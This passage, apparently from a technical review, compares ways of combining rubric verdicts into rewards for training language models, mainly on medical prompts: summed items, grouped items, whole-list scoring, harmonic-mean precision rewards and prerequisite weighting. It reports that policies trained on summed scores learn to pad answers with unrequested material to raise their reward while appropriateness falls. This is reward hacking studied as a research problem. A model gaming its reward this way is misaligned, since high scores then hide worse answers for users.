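A decisive experiment would train the same model several times on a fixed set of medical prompts and items, changing only the weights. The runs would use equal weights, experts' weights, the experts' weights in reverse order, several random draws, and a weighting that gives critical items about 65% of the total. The prompts, judge, number of steps and penalty for drifting from the original model would stay the same. Within each run, all responses to a prompt would be scored with the same weights.

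The researchers would then score each trained policy under every weighting. If a policy trained with equal weights scores nearly as high under the experts' weights as a policy trained on those weights, the choice of weights would have mattered little by the experts' own standard. If it scores much lower, the weights matter in training, even if the two policies have the same average on some other test. Publishing how often each policy meets each item would show which items it does worse on than the other policies.

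This comparison can't show whether the policies are good, because all the scores come from the same items. Physicians would need to compare the policies' answers, without seeing the rubric, with answers from the untrained model and from a policy trained with the added item on scope. If they rated the policies from every weighting below both of these, the choice of weights wouldn't matter, but every choice would produce a relatively poor policy.

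The researchers would also need to start from a policy that sometimes meets the critical items and record how often those items vary within a group. Otherwise, a null result could just mean that training had no successes to reinforce. Repeating the experiment from a policy that almost never meets the critical items would test the within-group explanation directly.

Three runs per weighting are too few to detect modest effects. If appropriateness varies between runs by about 2.2 points, as it did with the original medical weights, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two weightings would take about ten runs of each. A 6-point difference would take about four of each.

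## Training runs that change how items are combined

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the damage in medical training to additive aggregation, whatever the weights. If that is right, combining the verdicts differently should improve the policy even when the wording of every item stays the same.

The combining rule makes almost no difference on stored responses, but the results are different when a policy trains on the combined score. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the items and verdicts the same and compared a flat list with a hierarchy of items, with and without reweighting. Neither the hierarchy nor the new weights consistently improved accuracy. Reweighting the flat list raised accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points with one judge.

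### Credit for complete groups

Conjunctive aggregation credits a group of items only when a response meets all of them. If $W_g$ is the total weight of the items in group $g$ and $c_j$ is the verdict on item $j$, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_g W_g\prod_{j\in g}c_j}{\sum_g W_g}$$

The product is 1 when every verdict in the group is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy meets item $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the other items. As the policy gets better at item $i$, its average reward rises at the rate

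$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_g}{\sum_h W_h}\prod_{j\in g,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

Improving an item therefore pays in proportion to the chance that the response meets the rest of its group.

In an invented group for the fever question, the three items are judging the urgency correctly, explaining how to take a temperature, and mentioning fluids. Each has a weight of 1. The table shows how much the average reward before normalization rises when the policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet an item.

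| Item | Chance of meeting it | Items summed | Items grouped | Items grouped, once urgency is at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging urgency | 20% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Explaining temperature | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Mentioning fluids | 80% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

A sum rewards all three improvements equally, while grouping rewards improving urgency four times as much as improving fluids, because urgency is the item most often missing. Once the policy usually gets the urgency right, grouping rewards explaining the temperature most.

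The items' own weights don't affect the proportions among the payoffs within a group. Tripling the weight of urgency would raise the group's total from 3 to 5, which would increase all three payoffs by two-thirds.

A high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another. One training prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 items form four groups: recognizing an emergency (25% of the weight), possible diagnoses (51%), tests to expect (15%) and clear communication (9%). An answer that never recommends urgent care can earn three-quarters of the reward.

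### The same items under different rules

The researchers had a language model sort each medical checklist into two to five groups, then trained Qwen3-4B on the same prompts as before. One version kept the items' exact wording and asked the judge for a single verdict on each group. The full method rewrote each group as a paragraph ending in a *failure clause*. This clause names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole group fail.

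They also tried whole-list scoring, in which the judge gives one score from 1 to 10 for the entire rubric, as Gunjal and colleagues proposed. The table gives averages over three runs for each trained model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Items summed | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Items grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
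| Whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Full method with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |

Grouping alone recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost by training on the sum. Every run with grouped items beat every run with summed items, and coverage did not fall. The pattern was similar in the 8-billion-parameter model, where appropriateness was 29.5 with a sum, about 41 with grouping and 47.6 with whole-list scoring. GPT-5.6-luna, a stricter judge, also scored the smaller model higher with grouping (22.4) than with a sum (14.4).

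These runs support the view that summing the items does harm, but they don't show that strict conjunction is what fixes it. Whole-list scoring, which doesn't require a response to meet every item, did as well as the full method. A version that gave each group zero to three points instead of all or nothing also did as well. None of these rewards adds a fixed amount for each item regardless of the rest of the answer.

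The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also compares summed and whole-list scoring, in training a medical model. After 200 steps, the policy trained on the sum scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, and the policy trained on whole-list scoring scored 50.5. With a penalty for length, the scores fell to 3.8 and 31.9. The sum-trained policy's answers were about twice as long, and it met 90% of the positive items in training, compared with 73% for the other policy. The report suggests that a whole-list score stops rising once further items no longer change the judge's impression, while a sum keeps rewarding each one. Because it met 90% of the positive items, the sum-trained policy was close to the point where any positive weights would favor the same response, so changing the weights could have little effect.

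### Shorter answers and smaller steps

Shorter answers had barely helped when the reward was a sum, and length doesn't explain the advantage of grouping either. When both policies were limited to 2,048 tokens per answer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the full method's answers better in 83% of the medical pairs where its preference was stable.

Penalizing drift from the original model had also failed with a sum, but it worked much better with the full method. At $\beta=0.01$, the full method reached an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5, with answers of about 4,900 characters. With a sum and the same penalty, appropriateness was 27.9 and coverage 27.7, with answers of 12,300 characters. Grouping with a mild penalty thus kept most of the untrained model's appropriateness and about half of the coverage gain that the full method achieves without a penalty.

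At $\beta=0.04$, both policies stayed close to the untrained model. The full method led by 4.3 points, less than the 5-point threshold the researchers had set in advance to test their explanation.

### Why a gap remains

Without a drift penalty, even the full method left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. One reason is that the method still adds up the groups' scores, so a longer answer can earn more by completing more groups. When the researchers appended a lot of relevant but unrequested material to answers to 35 medical prompts, the summed reward rose by 41 points out of 100 and the full method's reward rose by 49.

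Grouping reduced the reward for naming something without discussing it from 7.3 points to about zero. But deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.8 points with grouped items and 2.2 with the full method, compared with 0.9 with a sum. The drops were probably small because the untrained model's answers already failed many groups, and removing another required item from a failed group doesn't lower the score further.

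Grouping may also delay the decline more than it prevents it. In repeated runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps when the reward was a sum. With the full method, it was still 50.3 at step 50 but fell to 35.3 by step 300. The full method's policy had higher coverage by then, so it wasn't simply learning less.

Another part of the gap arises because the rubrics leave out important faults, as Mahmoud and colleagues explain. The item on whether an answer is relevant and suitable in scope had improved training on a sum of the items, and it also helped when the researchers combined the items using other rules.

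| Training reward | Original items | With the added item |
|---|---|---|
| Items summed | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The item adds 6 to 8 points under every rule, and replacing the sum with either alternative adds about 10 points with or without the item. The two explanations therefore seem to describe separate problems. Fixing both still leaves appropriateness at least 10 points below the untrained model.

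The science results fit the diagnosis less well. Training on a sum had lost 11.2 points there. Grouping the items verbatim, scoring the whole list and rewriting the items one by one each recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while the full method recovered 7.5. The researchers suspect that a judge struggles to check several long derivations in one verdict unless they are first rewritten as a coherent description. In dialogue, grouping the items verbatim recovered the entire loss in the one run they compared.

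### Checking every sentence

Ryu and colleagues changed both the combining rule and what the judge measures. They divide each response into sentences, and the judge links each item the response meets to the sentences that help meet it. Each of these items has one unit of credit, split equally among its linked sentences, so five sentences repeating the same advice get a fifth of a unit each. Sentences with enough credit count as necessary, and the judge separately checks whether each one is correct.

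The reward is the harmonic mean of precision $P$, the share of sentences that pass both checks, and coverage of the items $C$:

$$F=\frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

An answer that scores 0.5 on both coverage and precision has an ordinary average and a harmonic mean of 0.5. A padded answer with a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.2 has a higher average, 0.55, but a lower harmonic mean, 0.33. The table compares the harmonic-mean reward with others on medical prompts. The scores in the last two columns come from GPT-5.4, which judged the answers without a rubric.

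| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to untrained model, RubricHub | Preferred to untrained model, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Weighted sum, with items added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall comparison with an untrained answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Harmonic mean of coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 74.1% |

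On RubricHub, the win rate was 68.0% with the new reward, compared with 10.6% with the best sum-based method. Answers shrank from about 8,700 characters to 3,500. Coverage was 6 points lower than with the sum-based method but still well above the untrained model's 22.6%.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the new measurement. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean with an ordinary average, precision was slightly higher, at 55.3%, and coverage fell to 26.2%. The harmonic mean therefore kept coverage higher, but precision rose under either rule. Adding two yes-or-no items on necessity and correctness had produced a win rate of only 4.3%, probably because an item that requires every sentence to be necessary gives a policy no credit for cutting only some of its padding, whereas the share of necessary sentences rises with each cut.

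The win rates may overstate the method's benefit, because the final judge favored accuracy and brevity, much as the reward did. When Ryu and colleagues repeated the comparison with different instructions for the judge, the win rate was 84.8%. The training judge was also better at checking facts than at deciding what was necessary. The correlation between its verdicts and those of three stronger models was 0.70 on correctness but only 0.53 on necessity.

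### Prerequisites and extreme scores

A designer can also withhold credit from particular items whose prerequisites fail. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call their version GEAR. A language model first marks which items depend on others. For instance, citing evidence should earn little if the facts are wrong. If the judge gives an item a score of $p$ and its prerequisite has a score of $s$, the item's adjusted score is

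$$q=p\,[\,s+(1-s)\lambda\,]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of credit an item keeps when its prerequisite fails, set at 0.2 for strong prerequisites and 0.6 for weak ones. With a strong prerequisite, an item scored 0.9 drops to 0.83 if the prerequisite scores 0.9, and to 0.25 if the prerequisite scores 0.1. The adjusted scores go into the usual weighted sum.

Across three tests in medicine, writing and law, training with GEAR instead of an ordinary sum raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 66.4 to 72.6 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 66.6 to 73.9. Removing all credit when a prerequisite failed did worse than the ordinary sum, at about 64 for both models, so stricter rules don't always help. When Lv and colleagues instead wrote the prerequisites into the items and kept the ordinary sum, they got a little over half of GEAR's gain. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers in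 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not their expert accuracy.

For questions about images, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward to a response that fails one essential item or only partly meets two. The method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average, but it also changed several other parts of the reward, so the effect of this rule is unknown.

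Fan and colleagues improved a sum of item scores without grouping the items. Their judge's score for an item is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Such scores have no upper limit, so one very confident verdict can outweigh several others. They used *dual-center clipping*, which divides all the scores in a GRPO group into a low and a high cluster and finds the median of each. It then raises any score below the low median to that median and lowers any score above the high median to that one. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on a writing test before this training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores, and 52.2 after training on the clipped scores.

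This 6.4-point gain shows that a sum can improve a lot when no item dominates through the scale of its scores. Training on sums had already improved writing, so the result doesn't test the problem found in medicine.

### Costs of stricter scoring

Requiring several items at once makes success rarer. In the three-item group, the policy meets all three items in 8% of its responses, so a GRPO group of eight responses has about an even chance of including at least one success. With ten independent items at 50% each, only about one response in a thousand would succeed. Judging the whole rubric as a single group left about two-thirds of GRPO groups with identical rewards, and coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 when the rubric was split into two to five groups.

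*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measured a similar problem in training a model to search documents. A hit-or-miss reward varied within only 6.5% of groups, while a reward combining several search measures varied within 41.4%. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes a choice between sparse rewards, which require every item to be met, and ambiguous rewards, which count the share of items met.

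Two results on instruction following suggest that whether it is better to reward full or partial success depends on how often the policy succeeds. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick scored 58.1 when trained with a reward for meeting every item, compared with 53.6 for a reward based on the share met. The model already satisfied entire rubrics 51.4% of the time before training, and the test counted only complete successes. The share-based reward did better on the part of the test about remembering earlier instructions, with 64.4 against 56.4. *Light-IF* (2025) trained a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, which stagnated under a sparse reward but improved steadily under a denser one.

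Stricter rules also demand more of the judge. If separate verdicts are each 90% reliable and their errors are independent, a response that meets all ten items in a group will receive credit only 35% of the time. Asking for one verdict on the group avoids multiplying errors, but the judge has to assess all ten requirements at once. Verbatim grouping gave the most variable results of the medical alternatives, with runs between 31.9 and 38.8. Ryu and colleagues' reward needs extra judgments about every sentence, and GEAR needs a map of dependencies for every rubric.

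These methods can leave out things that a user who wants breadth would want included. ResearchQA tests how completely an answer surveys scientific literature. The full method of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored 61.1 on it, compared with 62.9 for a sum, a difference within the variation between runs. The precision reward lowered coverage on the same test from 64.4% to 58.9%. GPT-5.4 still preferred the answers of the model trained with that reward to the untrained model's 67% of the time, compared with 16% for the model trained on the sum. A user who needs an exhaustive list might not share that preference.

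### Weights that follow the policy

Grouping gives each item an effective weight that depends on the policy's current performance. If the policy meets two items in the same group independently, their effective weights are inversely proportional to how often it meets them. In the fever example, urgency started with four times the effective weight of fluids, but its weight fell slightly below that of fluids once the policy judged urgency correctly 90% of the time. A designer could choose fixed weights that match these proportions at one moment, but they would no longer match once the policy improved.

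The harmonic mean behaves similarly. A small gain in coverage raises the score $(P/C)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in precision. This ratio is about four at the untrained medical model's averages, but at the averages of the policy trained on a sum, precision raises the score twice as much as coverage. An expert asked for a single ratio would have to choose which of these two situations it should fit.

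Fan and Yoon pursued the same aim but still summed the items, adding weight to groups of items that the policy often failed. Yazdani and colleagues instead estimate a response's quality from its whole pattern of verdicts, giving more influence to items that separate the current responses well. On hard items in medicine and science, their method beat ordinary training by 2.8 to 5.6 points. But adaptation doesn't always help. POW3R, which also favored items that varied among responses, did worse than leaving the weights unchanged.

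Grouping items still requires expert judgment about which items belong together and how much each group counts. Experts no longer have to decide whether urgency deserves three or five times the weight of fluids if both are in the same group. In the car accident rubric, the list of possible diagnoses has twice the weight of recognizing an emergency only because its items originally had more points. None of these studies trained policies with different group weights while keeping the groups fixed, so the effect of changing the weights is unknown.
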